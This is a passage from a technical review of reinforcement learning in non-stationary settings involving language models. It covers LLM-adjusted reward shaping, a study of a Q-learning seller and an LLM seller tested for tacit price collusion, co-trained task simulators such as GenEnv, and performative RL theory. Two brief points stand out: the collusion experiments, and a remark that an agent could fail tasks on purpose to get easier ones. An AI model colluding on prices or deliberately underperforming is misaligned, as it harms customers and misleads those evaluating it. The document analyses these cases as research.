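Success goes up and down as $\alpha$ rises, but it should fall if large changes in the weights caused the collapse. At 0.5, where the weights move halfway to the LLM's latest answer after every episode, the team does almost as well as at 0.2. The pattern may reflect a couple of unlucky runs. The later five-run experiment confirms that 0.2 works in this game, but doesn't show whether 0.1 and 0.3 really work less well.

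It is also unclear how much the weights changed. The researchers set the LLM's temperature to 0.1, which makes it choose its most likely answer most of the time, and the paper doesn't report how much its answers varied. Smoothing in the buffer should largely average out random variation, but it does the least to remove lasting changes of instruction, so those ought to be the greater danger.

The shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the game's own reward, so a collapse caused by variation in the shaping reward would be more surprising, though not impossible. But 5% of the game's reward is about 0.06 per step, and the average margin between action values in a trained Simple Spread team was just 0.027, so small errors could change many decisions. This comparison is rough because the mixer rescales the agents' values.

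The results of further training are the hardest to reconcile with drift. Keddouri and colleagues took a team trained with smoothed weights, which succeeded 80.0% of the time, and fixed the weights at those for one of three instructions. After another 5,000 episodes, success was 0.0% for rushing to landmarks, 0.5% for avoiding collisions and 0.0% for team coordination. The weights did not drift during this training, and even if the program had kept the old buffer, the new episodes would have replaced all its contents.

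The researchers conclude that changing the reward late in training destabilises the team in the same way as changing it earlier. However, the freeze schedule also allows abrupt changes between phases, and teams trained under it reached 84.1%. A conflict between the coordination instruction and the task is an unlikely cause, because the instruction gave the highest weight to covering all the landmarks, which is the task itself.

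The natural control would be to continue training the same team with its old weights. If success still fell to zero, the problem would be in how training resumed. For example, the researchers changed the learning rate and exploration rate at that point, and the program may have started with an empty buffer.

### Recomputing stored rewards

Another way to test the explanation is to recompute each shaping reward when the learner samples the transition. Keddouri and colleagues didn't try this. They write that off-policy learners store shaped rewards and not the quantities needed to recompute them, but that is a choice the programmer makes. The program could store the game's reward $r$ and the five features of each state, then calculate

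$$r + w_{\text{now}}\cdot\big[\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big].$$

A batch of 32 Simple Spread episodes contains 800 transitions, so this would add very little arithmetic and no LLM calls.

Both terms must use the current weights. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only the term for the next state would break the cancellation. When both are updated, every transition in the batch uses the same potential, so differences in the transitions' age no longer distort the comparison between actions. But the correct values, $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s;w_{\text{now}})$, still shift whenever the LLM revises the weights, and the networks then have to learn the new values.

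Recomputing the rewards would therefore separate the effect of outdated rewards from that of this moving target. If the team whose weights were revised after every episode recovered to 74% or more, outdated rewards would be the likely cause of the collapse. If it stayed near 15%, the cause would have to be the shifting values, the potential of the last state or a fault in the program. Giving the networks the five current weights as extra inputs would help to test whether the shifting values were the cause, because the networks could then learn how the values depend on the weights. Setting the last state's potential to zero would test whether that potential was the cause.

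The closest existing experiment is in *PEBBLE* (2021), where a learner's reward comes from a model of a teacher's preferences. *PEBBLE* recomputes every reward in the buffer whenever that model changes, which significantly improved performance in ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot. But the model supplied the whole reward, without a potential, so an outdated reward could describe a different task. In the QMIX study, outdated rewards affect only a small shaping term.

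*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* is closer in design. It recomputes the stored shaping rewards whenever its potential changes, every 4,000 steps. Otherwise, the 200,000-transition buffer would mix rewards from about 50 versions of the potential. Agents learned faster with this method than with the task reward alone on the main test tasks, but the experiments include no comparison without recomputation. The paper also warns that frequent changes to the shaping reward may hinder convergence, which recomputation doesn't prevent. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review found no controlled study comparing these ways of storing rewards.

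## A Q-learning seller against a language-model seller

An LLM that competes with the learner can affect both the reward and the next state in every round. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, simulated a market in which a tabular Q-learner and an LLM each sell a product, to see whether the two would keep prices high without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. They ran two versions of the experiment ten times each. The sellers never settled on a common price, and their prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. The runs were far too short to test whether Q-learning converges against an LLM.

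### The market and the sellers

In each round, both sellers name a price at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to make, and seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units for a profit of $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$. If both charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in that round by changing its price alone. At this competitive price, each earns 0.223 a round. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each.

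A seller can gain by undercutting a rival's high price, as a player can gain by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.62, it earns 0.355 in that round, while the other's profit falls to 0.236.

The Q-learner's state is the pair of prices from the previous round. It uses the standard Q-learning update, with its profit as the reward, a constant step size of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. In round $t$, it picks a random price with probability $e^{-0.004t}$ and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimated value. This probability falls to a half after about 170 rounds and to about 2% after 1,000.

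The LLM is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Its prompt gives the unit cost, the discount factor and the round number, but not the formula for sales. The prompt also includes both sellers' prices and the LLM's own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, and the pricing plan the LLM wrote in the previous round.

### What the learner can see of the LLM

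The LLM's output enters the learner's state directly. If the LLM's price depended only on the last pair of prices, with fixed probabilities, the learner would face an ordinary induced MDP. But the LLM's prompt includes up to 100 rounds and the learner's state includes only one, so even a frozen LLM can carry memory that is hidden from the learner. That memory can last longer than 100 rounds, because the LLM can copy information from one plan to the next indefinitely. The round number could also make the LLM's behaviour change over time.

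Even without these problems, Watkins and Dayan's theorem wouldn't cover this learner. Its step size never shrinks, and its exploration ends too soon. Its exploration probabilities $e^{-0.004t}$ add up to about 250, so it would pick only about 250 random prices even if the game went on forever.

### Pre-training and the two conditions

A new Q-learner behaves almost at random, so Keppo and colleagues first trained pairs of Q-learners against each other. They took their stopping rule from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of Q-learning sellers. Training ends when the price with the highest estimate has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods in every state for both learners, or after a billion periods if that never happens.

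Each trained Q-learner then competed against the LLM for up to 1,000 rounds. In the frozen condition, the Q-learner kept its table of estimates unchanged. In the adaptive condition, it continued updating the table and exploring.

For these games, Keppo and colleagues used a different test of convergence. A run counts as converged when the two prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. The table shows the results, with two pairs of LLMs for comparison. Each row covers ten runs.

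| Sellers | Average rounds to convergence | Reported price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLMs | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two LLMs, one unable to see its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| LLM and frozen Q-learner | Never converged | 1.51 | 2% |
| LLM and adaptive Q-learner | Never converged | 1.58 | 8% |

Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that pairing different algorithms disrupts collusion entirely is too strong for the adaptive condition. They classify collusion as low in that condition and medium between the LLMs with unequal information, even though the reported price was slightly higher in the adaptive condition.

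The prices also aren't quite comparable. For runs that never converged, the reported figure is the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, so the reported gap between these runs and the two LLMs may overstate the real difference.

### What 1,000 rounds can test

The 5% test measures whether the sellers agree on a price, not whether either has stopped learning. The frozen Q-learner had stopped by design, yet its runs failed the test. Two LLMs told to consider only immediate profit passed it after 159 rounds, at the competitive price. In the adaptive condition, exploration can also cause a failure. If the exploration schedule restarted when the learner met the LLM, the learner would still set about two random prices between rounds 900 and 1,000, and one can be enough to interrupt a streak of 100 rounds.

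The stopping rule from pre-training is closer to what the convergence theorem describes, but it requires 100 times as many rounds as the longest game against the LLM, so no learner could have satisfied it in those games.

The learner's table was too large for it to learn much in 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues don't state how many prices it could choose from, but they follow the design of Calvano and colleagues, who used 15. If the learner also had 15, its table has $15 \times 15 = 225$ states and $225 \times 15 = 3{,}375$ state-action pairs, and 1,000 rounds are enough to update at most 30% of the pairs even once. Each update keeps 85% of the old estimate, so replacing about 90% of it takes 14 updates ($0.85^{14} \approx 0.10$), which the learner could do for at most 71 pairs. To play well, it needs to find out what happens after each of several prices in the states it now visits, though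 it doesn't need to relearn the whole table.

Other simulations indicate how long learners take to settle. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners took 850,000 periods on average. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested other learning algorithms in a simpler market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. When neither learner used its rival's prices to work out what other prices would have earned, the market took a median of 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price. When both did, it took at most 10,000.

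Running the LLM for that many rounds would be slow. The 20 games against Q-learners took about 520 hours, or 26 hours per 1,000 rounds. At that speed, 100,000 rounds would take about 108 days and 850,000 rounds two and a half years. Bichler and colleagues tested a faster set-up, in which the LLM chooses a probability for each price and the program draws prices from that distribution for 25 periods before consulting the LLM again. If each call took as long as before, 100,000 rounds would take a little over four days. However, the result would apply only to an LLM used in this way, and they found that such choices strongly affect prices.

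### Why two Q-learners often settle

Calvano and colleagues had no guarantee that two Q-learners would settle on fixed strategies. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of step size and exploration schedule, and nearly all met the stopping rule. In their main experiment, average profits were 85% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In 36% of those sessions, the strategies settled but prices kept repeating a cycle.

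The sessions settled only once exploration had nearly ended. From then on, each learner almost always followed its own estimates, so the environment it presented to the other hardly changed. Theorems for several learners need stronger conditions than a nearly unchanging environment, and *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) describes the theory for several learners as still far less developed than the theory for one.

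The end of exploration can also make the stopping rule misleading. Suppose both learners' tables start at zero and both happen to charge 1.78 throughout the exploration phase. The estimate for repeating 1.78 becomes positive, while the estimate for undercutting stays at zero because neither learner has tried it. They then charge 1.78 forever, and the estimate for doing so approaches $0.323/(1-0.95) = 6.46$. After 100,000 periods they pass the stopping rule without having learned what a price cut would earn.

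Chica and colleagues prove that learners can lock in a price in this way with positive probability, and give a lower bound on that probability. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance events during exploration can determine which price the learners settle on. The rule detects that the learners' choices have stopped changing, but it can't show that their estimates are right.

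How much the learners explored beforehand therefore matters. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues reduced exploration 1,000 times more slowly than Keppo and colleagues did, so that random choices alone would update each state-action pair about 20 times. They considered four updates barely enough. If Keppo and colleagues also used their listed schedule in pre-training, each learner made only about 250 random choices for 3,375 pairs, nearly all in the first 1,000 periods. Most of the wait for 100,000 unchanged periods would then have tested only whether two learners that no longer explored kept repeating themselves.

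### Meeting a new partner

A Q-learner that has settled with one partner may do badly with another, even one trained in the same way. Calvano and colleagues paired their trained sellers with new partners, switched exploration off and let them keep learning. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered quickly to somewhat below its original level. The sellers settled again in less than a tenth of the original training time, which was still tens of thousands of periods.

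*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the test with learning switched off, using 1,024 trained pairs. Prices were measured on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Sellers averaged 0.669 with their original partners and 0.134 in 2,000 random new pairings. New pairs averaged only 0.138 even when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

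A trained seller's table is accurate, at best, for the states it visited often. As exploration fades, a pair of sellers keeps returning to a few states. Suppose both settle on a price of 1.78. Each seller then keeps updating its estimate for repeating that price, but may have seen the state in which it charged 1.78 and its rival charged 1.59 only a few times, early in training. Its estimates for that state may still be close to their starting values, or may reflect a training partner that was choosing prices at random. A new rival that charges 1.59 puts the seller in this state. The seller's reply may be almost arbitrary, and can lead both sellers into another unfamiliar state.

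When a seller's partner is frozen, the seller faces an ordinary MDP with 225 states, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate each seller's best policy exactly. A seller could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average by changing its policy against its original partner. Both sellers were already playing their best policy in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The main training runs stopped after two million steps, whether or not strategies had settled, but the average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule.

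Calvano and colleagues had reported that both sellers played a best response in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference to the method of calculation. As they read it, the earlier study considers a single departure from the learned strategy, whereas their own calculation lets a seller plan a series of price changes that anticipates the rival's replies.

### Does the learner fail to understand signals?

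Keppo and colleagues offer another explanation for the low prices. In their view, the LLM holds its price steady to signal cooperation, and the Q-learner can't interpret the signal. In one frozen run, the LLM wrote that it was keeping its price at 1.59 to encourage stability. When the learner charged 1.51, the LLM lowered its price to match.

Part of this explanation must be right, because the learner sees only one past round and so can't distinguish a rival that has held its price for 50 rounds from one that has just set it. But the main evidence for the explanation is the LLM's written reasoning, which Keppo and colleagues themselves say doesn't show how the model reaches its decisions.

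The Q-learner also responds to its rival's price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) changed one seller's price and measured the other's response in the next period. After a price cut, Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95 lowered their own price by 1.27 times the cut. The five LLMs given the same test responded far less, by 0.02 to 0.43 times the cut. After a price rise, the Q-learners lowered their price by 1.26 times the rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in 960 of their 1,024 pairs. If the trained Q-learner responds the same way when an LLM raises its price to invite higher prices, it will cut its own price.

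A rival doesn't have to understand signals to follow a high price, either. Bichler and colleagues report that LLMs kept prices up against simple rules that undercut the other seller's last price. The LLM set a high price, and the rule stayed just below it. Against slower learning algorithms, one type of LLM seller instead profited by undercutting them. Bichler and colleagues could explain that behaviour with a simple search procedure that uses no language.

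Two sellers can fail to collude even when both use Q-learning. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies two Q-learners without memory that differ only in how much they explore, and proves that if one never explores and the other explores at a constant rate, the first eventually settles on the competitive price.

The re-matching results suggest that much of the effect comes from facing an unfamiliar rival. The table converts Keppo and colleagues' prices to the index used by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

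| Sellers | Price index |
|---|---|
| Two LLMs | 0.73 |
| Two Q-learners trained together | 0.67 |
| Adaptive Q-learner and LLM | 0.24 |
| Frozen Q-learner and a program that always charges the monopoly price (Q-learner's price only) | 0.22 |
| Two frozen Q-learners from different pairs | 0.13 |
| Frozen Q-learner and LLM | 0.07 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for the LLM with a Q-learner use the lower price in a single round, while the re-matching figures are long-run averages. Still, frozen Q-learners price low against rivals that run the same algorithm, and even against a rival that never undercuts them, so low prices can arise without an LLM that misjudges its rival.

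Keppo and colleagues could separate the two explanations by re-pairing their own trained Q-learners for 1,000 rounds and scoring the games in the same way. If prices again ended about 2% above the competitive level in the frozen condition and 8% in the adaptive one, there would be little left for the LLM's signals to explain. If prices ended much higher, something specific to the LLM would explain the difference. Calvano and colleagues' training sessions each took a few seconds of computing time, so this test would take almost no time compared with the 520 hours spent on the LLM.

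## A simulator that is retrained on the learner's behaviour

The LLM in the pricing experiments reacted to the Q-learner's prices but was not retrained during the games. An LLM can also generate the learner's environment and be trained on the learner's results. The environment then changes because the learner changes, whereas a provider's updates are unrelated to the learner. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM that writes practice tasks and learns to match them to the learner's ability.

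### A task generator with a difficulty target

GenEnv's learner, the agent, is also an LLM. The agent and the simulator both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The simulator writes batches of tasks, often variations on an existing one. Each task has a prompt describing the goal and the available tools, and a way to check the answer, such as a reference answer or a program that runs the agent's tool calls. Unlike a simulation of a building, the simulator doesn't predict the result of each action.

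If the agent solves $k$ of $n$ variations, its success rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and the simulator receives the reward

$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat p - 0.5)^2}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from one half. Guo and colleagues chose one half as the target because the agent learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. They prove, under an assumption about the gradients, that the expected squared size of the agent's update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ up to constant factors, where $p$ is the chance of success. The product $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and 0.12 at the agent's initial success rate of 13.8%.

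Training lasts ten rounds, or epochs. In each epoch, the simulator writes tasks and the agent attempts them. The program updates the agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts and makes the better ones more likely. It then fine-tunes the simulator on the simulator's own tasks, weighting each in proportion to $e^R$, with a penalty that keeps the simulator close to its original version. The simulator's learning rate is half the agent's, and the agent also trains on valid attempts from earlier epochs.

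Before each simulator update, a filter removes groups of tasks whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. With four variations per group, only groups with exactly two successes remain. If all tasks were equally hard, about 8% of groups would remain at the initial success rate. Guo and colleagues write that the simulator adapts fastest early in training, which is hard to reconcile with such a strict filter. The reward also has little effect after filtering, because even with $\beta = 10$ the weights of the remaining groups differ by at most 10%.

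Training improved the agent's scores on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks described in text | 14.2 | 54.5 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 7.0 | 41.8 |
| API-Bank | Using tools | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Bamboogle | Questions that combine several facts | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips | 14.3 | 16.6 |

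The ALFWorld and BFCL figures are based on scores for individual steps or turns, so they aren't success rates for whole tasks. In a separate comparison on BFCL validation tasks, GenEnv scored 0.458. An agent trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 0.438, although that set was 3.3 times the size of the original training set. GenEnv also beat a version with a frozen simulator by 12.3%, so training the simulator seems to have helped.

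### What the training curves show about stability

These scores don't show whether the two models settled. The agent's training reward and accuracy are more relevant, and both rose steadily without collapsing. Its success rate on the simulator's tasks rose from 13.8% and stayed between roughly 40% and 60% for most of training, which Guo and colleagues describe as convergence to the target.

However, the success rate can stay at one half while both models keep changing, if the agent improves at the same pace as the tasks get harder. That may be what happened, since the task descriptions got longer during training and the agent's responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens by epoch 6. The initial rise in success could also have occurred with a frozen simulator, from the agent's learning alone. Testing every saved version of the agent on the tasks from every epoch would separate the agent's improvement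 from the change in task difficulty. The paper mentions no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the curves vary between runs.

Guo and colleagues support the convergence they observed with a theorem, but the theorem concerns a fixed agent. It bounds the chance that the simulator's reward ranks two types of task in the wrong order. If the tasks' true success rates differ by $\Delta$ in distance from the target, this chance is at most $4e^{-2\Delta^2 n/9}$ after $n$ attempts at each type. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the bound falls below 5% only after about 490 attempts. After four attempts, it is still above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

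The harm a changing simulator can do depends on what changes. If the agent's state includes the whole task and every task has a fixed correct answer, a new mix of tasks doesn't harm a tabular learner with full coverage, just as a change of adviser doesn't. The mix can still affect GenEnv's agent, which is a neural network. An updated simulator could also write a different reference answer for the same prompt, which would change the reward.

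### Other ways to adapt the environment

A learner that trains only on the newest tasks may forget how to solve older ones. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, address this by keeping every earlier environment and policy. An LLM writes both as Python programs, and the system measures the success rate $m_{ij}$ of each policy $i$ in each environment $j$. It then chooses the probabilities $p_i$ of using each policy to maximise the worst result:

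$$\max_p \min_j \sum_i p_i\,m_{ij}.$$

This gives the policy side of a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players choose their strategies at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a mixture of two specialised policies can do better in the worst case than either of them alone:

| | Success in environment 1 | Success in environment 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
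| Newer policy | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Each with probability 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The LLM next writes several candidate environments, and the system keeps the one in which the mixture does worst. An equilibrium exists for each table of results, but every round adds a row and a column, so the sequence of equilibria need not converge. In a simulated town not used in training, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone. On three standard maze tasks, both succeeded every time. These figures average only two runs of the whole process.

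*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) adapts the environment without changing any model weights. An LLM writes code for three-dimensional scenes, and its prompt for each new round includes the learner's earlier results. In the main experiment, the learner was a second LLM, which learned to navigate by adding rules to its own prompt. The scenes had eight levels of difficulty, and the system moved up a level when the learner's success passed a threshold. Success dropped at each new level and then recovered. On a separate benchmark, the learner reached 90%, compared with 72% after training at a fixed level and 50% without training.

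The feedback in the prompt acts as memory, so frozen weights alone don't make this environment stationary. But the rule in the experiment never lowers the difficulty level, so the level can change at most seven times. After that, any remaining drift has to come from differences between scenes at the same level.

Engineers can also restrict what adapts. In *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only the hints and error messages that the agent sees during training depend on its past failures. The tasks, tools and rewards stay fixed, and the agent gets no hints at evaluation. At the other extreme, *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to write questions, answer them and judge the answers. Every update to the learner therefore also changes its environment directly, and engineers cannot freeze one without freezing the other.

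### Stable and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning is the theory of environments that respond to the learner's policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the transition kernel and the reward depend on the policy in use. Write $V(\pi,\pi')$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ produces. They define two kinds of solution:

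- A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ is best for the environment it produces, so $V(\pi_S,\pi_S) \ge V(\pi,\pi_S)$ for every policy $\pi$.
- A performatively optimal policy $\pi_O$ is best once its own effect on the environment counts, so $V(\pi_O,\pi_O) \ge V(\pi,\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$.

Suppose engineers retrain the LLM that runs the delivery robot's intercom to discourage frequent callers. The LLM now buzzes with probability $0.75 - 0.5\theta$, where $\theta$ is the share of decisions outside in which the robot tries the door. If the robot only sorts parcels, the LLM buzzes 75% of the time, and trying the door is better. If the robot always tries the door, the LLM buzzes 25% of the time and sorting is better, so neither policy is stable.

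If the robot tries the door half of the time, the LLM also buzzes half of the time. Both actions are then worth 4, so no other policy does better in that environment, which makes this one stable. But the robot could get 4.19 by trying the door only about a quarter of the time, because the LLM would buzz more often. That policy is performatively optimal but not stable, because if the higher rate of buzzing were fixed, the robot would do best by trying the door every time.

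### When repeated retraining converges

Repeated retraining means finding the best policy for the current environment, deploying it, letting the environment respond, and starting again. The robot would alternate forever between always sorting and always trying the door, because even a tiny change in the chance of a buzz switches its best action completely if the chance crosses one half.

Mandal and colleagues make the learner's response gradual by adding a penalty, a technique called regularisation. In each round, the learner maximises

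$$\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)^2,$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty favours spreading visits evenly, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

They also give an example with one state and two actions. If the learner picks the first action with probability $\theta$, the rewards become $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ for the first action and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ for the second. The number $\varepsilon$ is the environment's sensitivity to the policy. With the penalty added and later rewards ignored, the best response is

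$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}\,\theta,$$

or 0 if this is negative. The stable policy is $\theta = \lambda/(2\lambda + 2\varepsilon)$. Each round reverses the learner's deviation from it and multiplies the size of that deviation by $\varepsilon/\lambda$, until it reaches the limit at 0. Retraining therefore converges if $\varepsilon < \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a start at 0.5, the first five rounds are:

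| Sensitivity $\varepsilon$ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Stable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |

A stable policy exists in every row, but at the highest sensitivity retraining never reaches it. In the middle row, about a third of the original deviation remains after ten rounds. A training run as short as GenEnv's could therefore look unstable even if it would eventually converge.

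For the general case, Mandal and colleagues assume that when $d$ changes by some distance, the rewards change by at most $\varepsilon_r$ times that distance and the kernel by at most $\varepsilon_p$ times. Retraining then converges to a stable policy of the penalised problem if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $S$ is the number of states.

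This condition is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. In the one-state example it requires $\lambda > 24\varepsilon$, when $\lambda > \varepsilon$ is enough. With two states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.5$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, the condition requires $\lambda > 65$. The penalty is then at least 32, while the largest possible return is 2 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so training would mostly push the learner to spread its visits evenly rather than to earn reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the required $\lambda$ is about 41,000.

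Mandal and colleagues also tested retraining in a grid world where a second agent could override the learner's moves. The second agent's response to the learner's policy could be gradual or sharp. With $\lambda = 1$, retraining did not converge when the response was very sharp. With a more gradual response, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough. They obtained similar results when the learner took one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem, with retraining converging for small steps but not for large ones.

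### Environments that respond gradually

An LLM simulator keeps its weights from one update to the next, so its tasks depend on its past as well as on the current learner. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to this case in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*. They assume that if the policy stays fixed, the influence of the old environment shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, so the environment approaches a limit. With a factor of 0.9, the old influence falls below 1% after 44 rounds; with a factor of 0.5, it takes seven.

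The learner can retrain every round or wait several rounds between retrainings for the environment to adjust. Rank and colleagues prove that both methods converge if the penalty is strong enough. Their bound for waiting allows a weaker penalty when the environment responds only slightly to the current policy in each round. Waiting also requires fewer retrainings, though it may take more rounds in total.

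These conditions are sufficient, and waiting between retrainings can prevent convergence in some environments. In the one-state example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining alternated between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the rewards now respond to a running average of the policy, which moves halfway towards the current policy each round. A learner that retrains every round converges to the stable policy of 0.17, because the environment only partly adjusts to each policy change before the next retraining. If the learner waits for the environment to settle each time, it alternates between 0 and 0.5 again.

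Rank and colleagues also propose a mixed method that waits between retrainings but uses data from all the intervening rounds, with more from the recent ones. In 20 trials in a grid world, it settled faster than the other two methods. But the score was each run's distance from its own final behaviour, so a run that settled on a poor policy could still score well.

### Stuck at a stable but inferior policy

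Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a case in which retraining makes no progress. Their environment has five states and four actions, and its transition probabilities depend on the policy. The reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. The learner receives a bonus for randomness and starts by choosing all four actions equally often.

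Every action then earns 0.25, so none is better than another, and the bonus favours staying random. The starting policy is therefore stable, and retraining never changed it. Starting slightly off balance wouldn't help much, because if the policy slightly favours the same action in every state, full retraining roughly halves that preference each round. Yet a learner that always chose one action would earn 1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.95, its total would be 20, compared with 5 for the random policy. Even with the bonus included, it would still do better, with 20 against 18.9.

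Chen and Huang's alternative accounts for the environment's response. It changes the policy slightly in many random directions, measures the value of each new policy in the environment that policy produces, and moves in the direction that looks best. They prove that the method approaches a performatively optimal policy if the response is smooth, the learner visits every state often enough and regularisation outweighs the environment's sensitivity. In the simulation, it did better than retraining, whether or not retraining used the bonus. But it evaluated about 800,000 policies, and with an LLM simulator, each evaluation would require retraining the simulator until it had adapted to the new policy.

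### Which assumptions a co-trained LLM meets

GenEnv fits the theory of gradual shifts better than it fits the original theory, because each retraining starts from the simulator's current weights. But the theory of gradual shifts requires the simulator to settle when the agent stays fixed, and Guo and colleagues don't prove that it does. The penalty for departing from the original simulator should help it settle, but fine-tuning a model on selected examples of its own output can strengthen its existing tendencies. The theorems also assume finite tables of states and actions, whereas GenEnv's states are texts and both of its models are neural networks.

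The environment's response also has to be smooth. GenEnv's filter has a sharp cut-off, but random variation in the agent's results blurs it. The chance that a group of four tasks passes the filter is $6p^2(1-p)^2$, which changes gradually with the agent's ability $p$. The threshold in *SIMWORLD STUDIO* fits this requirement less well, because a tiny improvement in the learner's measured success can raise the difficulty by a whole level.

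Performative optimality is also a poor goal for a system that generates practice tasks. If GenEnv's simulator always hit its target, every agent would succeed on half of the tasks it received. Every policy would then be performatively optimal, including one that failed on purpose to get easier tasks. Scores on fixed benchmarks are therefore a better measure of what the agent has learned.

Whether retraining converges depends mainly on the simulator's sensitivity, which Guo and colleagues do not report. The sensitivity may well be large, since they train the simulator to react to the agent's success.

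Engineers could estimate the simulator's sensitivity to the agent's policy by retraining one copy of the simulator against each of two saved versions of the agent until each copy's tasks stopped changing. They could sort the tasks into categories, such as by the number of tool calls needed, and measure how much the category frequencies differ between the two copies. Dividing that difference by the difference between the two agents' action probabilities on a fixed set of prompts would give a rough sensitivity. Repeating the retraining with the same agent would show how much of the difference is noise. The theorem requires the largest such ratio for any two policies, so this result would be only a lower estimate.

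## Update schedules that let two learners converge

An LLM that trains on a reward of its own is easier to model as a second player than as an environment that responds to the learner. Each player's best policy depends on the other's. If both keep learning, neither faces a fixed transition kernel. The main convergence proofs for this case restrict when, or how fast, the players' policies or estimates can change.

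### Markov games and equilibrium

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is an MDP with several players. The next state and each player's reward depend on the current state and all the players' actions. If all players but one hold fixed policies that depend only on the state, the remaining player faces an MDP induced by those policies, and an optimal policy in that MDP is a best reply to them.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best reply to the rest. For two players with policies $\pi$ and $\mu$, and with $V_i(\pi,\mu)$ as player $i$'s expected discounted reward, the pair $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ is an equilibrium if, from every starting state,

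$$V_1(\pi^*,\mu^*) \ge V_1(\pi,\mu^*) \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi^*,\mu^*) \ge V_2(\pi^*,\mu)$$

for all policies $\pi$ and $\mu$. Once the players reach an equilibrium, neither has a reason to change, so both induced MDPs can stay fixed. The equilibrium may still be a bad one, like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Every finite discounted Markov game has an equilibrium, but the players may have to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any predictable choice loses to some reply, so in the only equilibrium both players pick each move with probability one third.

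### Two players who keep correcting the same mistake

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) describes a small game in which simultaneous learning can cycle. Two players each choose A or B, trying to keep their own costs low. The game has two states, one with much lower costs than the other. In both states, a player's immediate cost is lowest if it matches the other's action. The game stays in the low-cost state with probability 0.5 whatever the players do. It moves from the high-cost state to the low-cost one with probability 0.25 if the actions match and 0.9 if they differ. The discount factor is 0.8.

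The players should choose the same action in the low-penalty state and different actions in the high-penalty state. Each player has four deterministic policies, so there are 16 policy pairs, four of which are equilibria.

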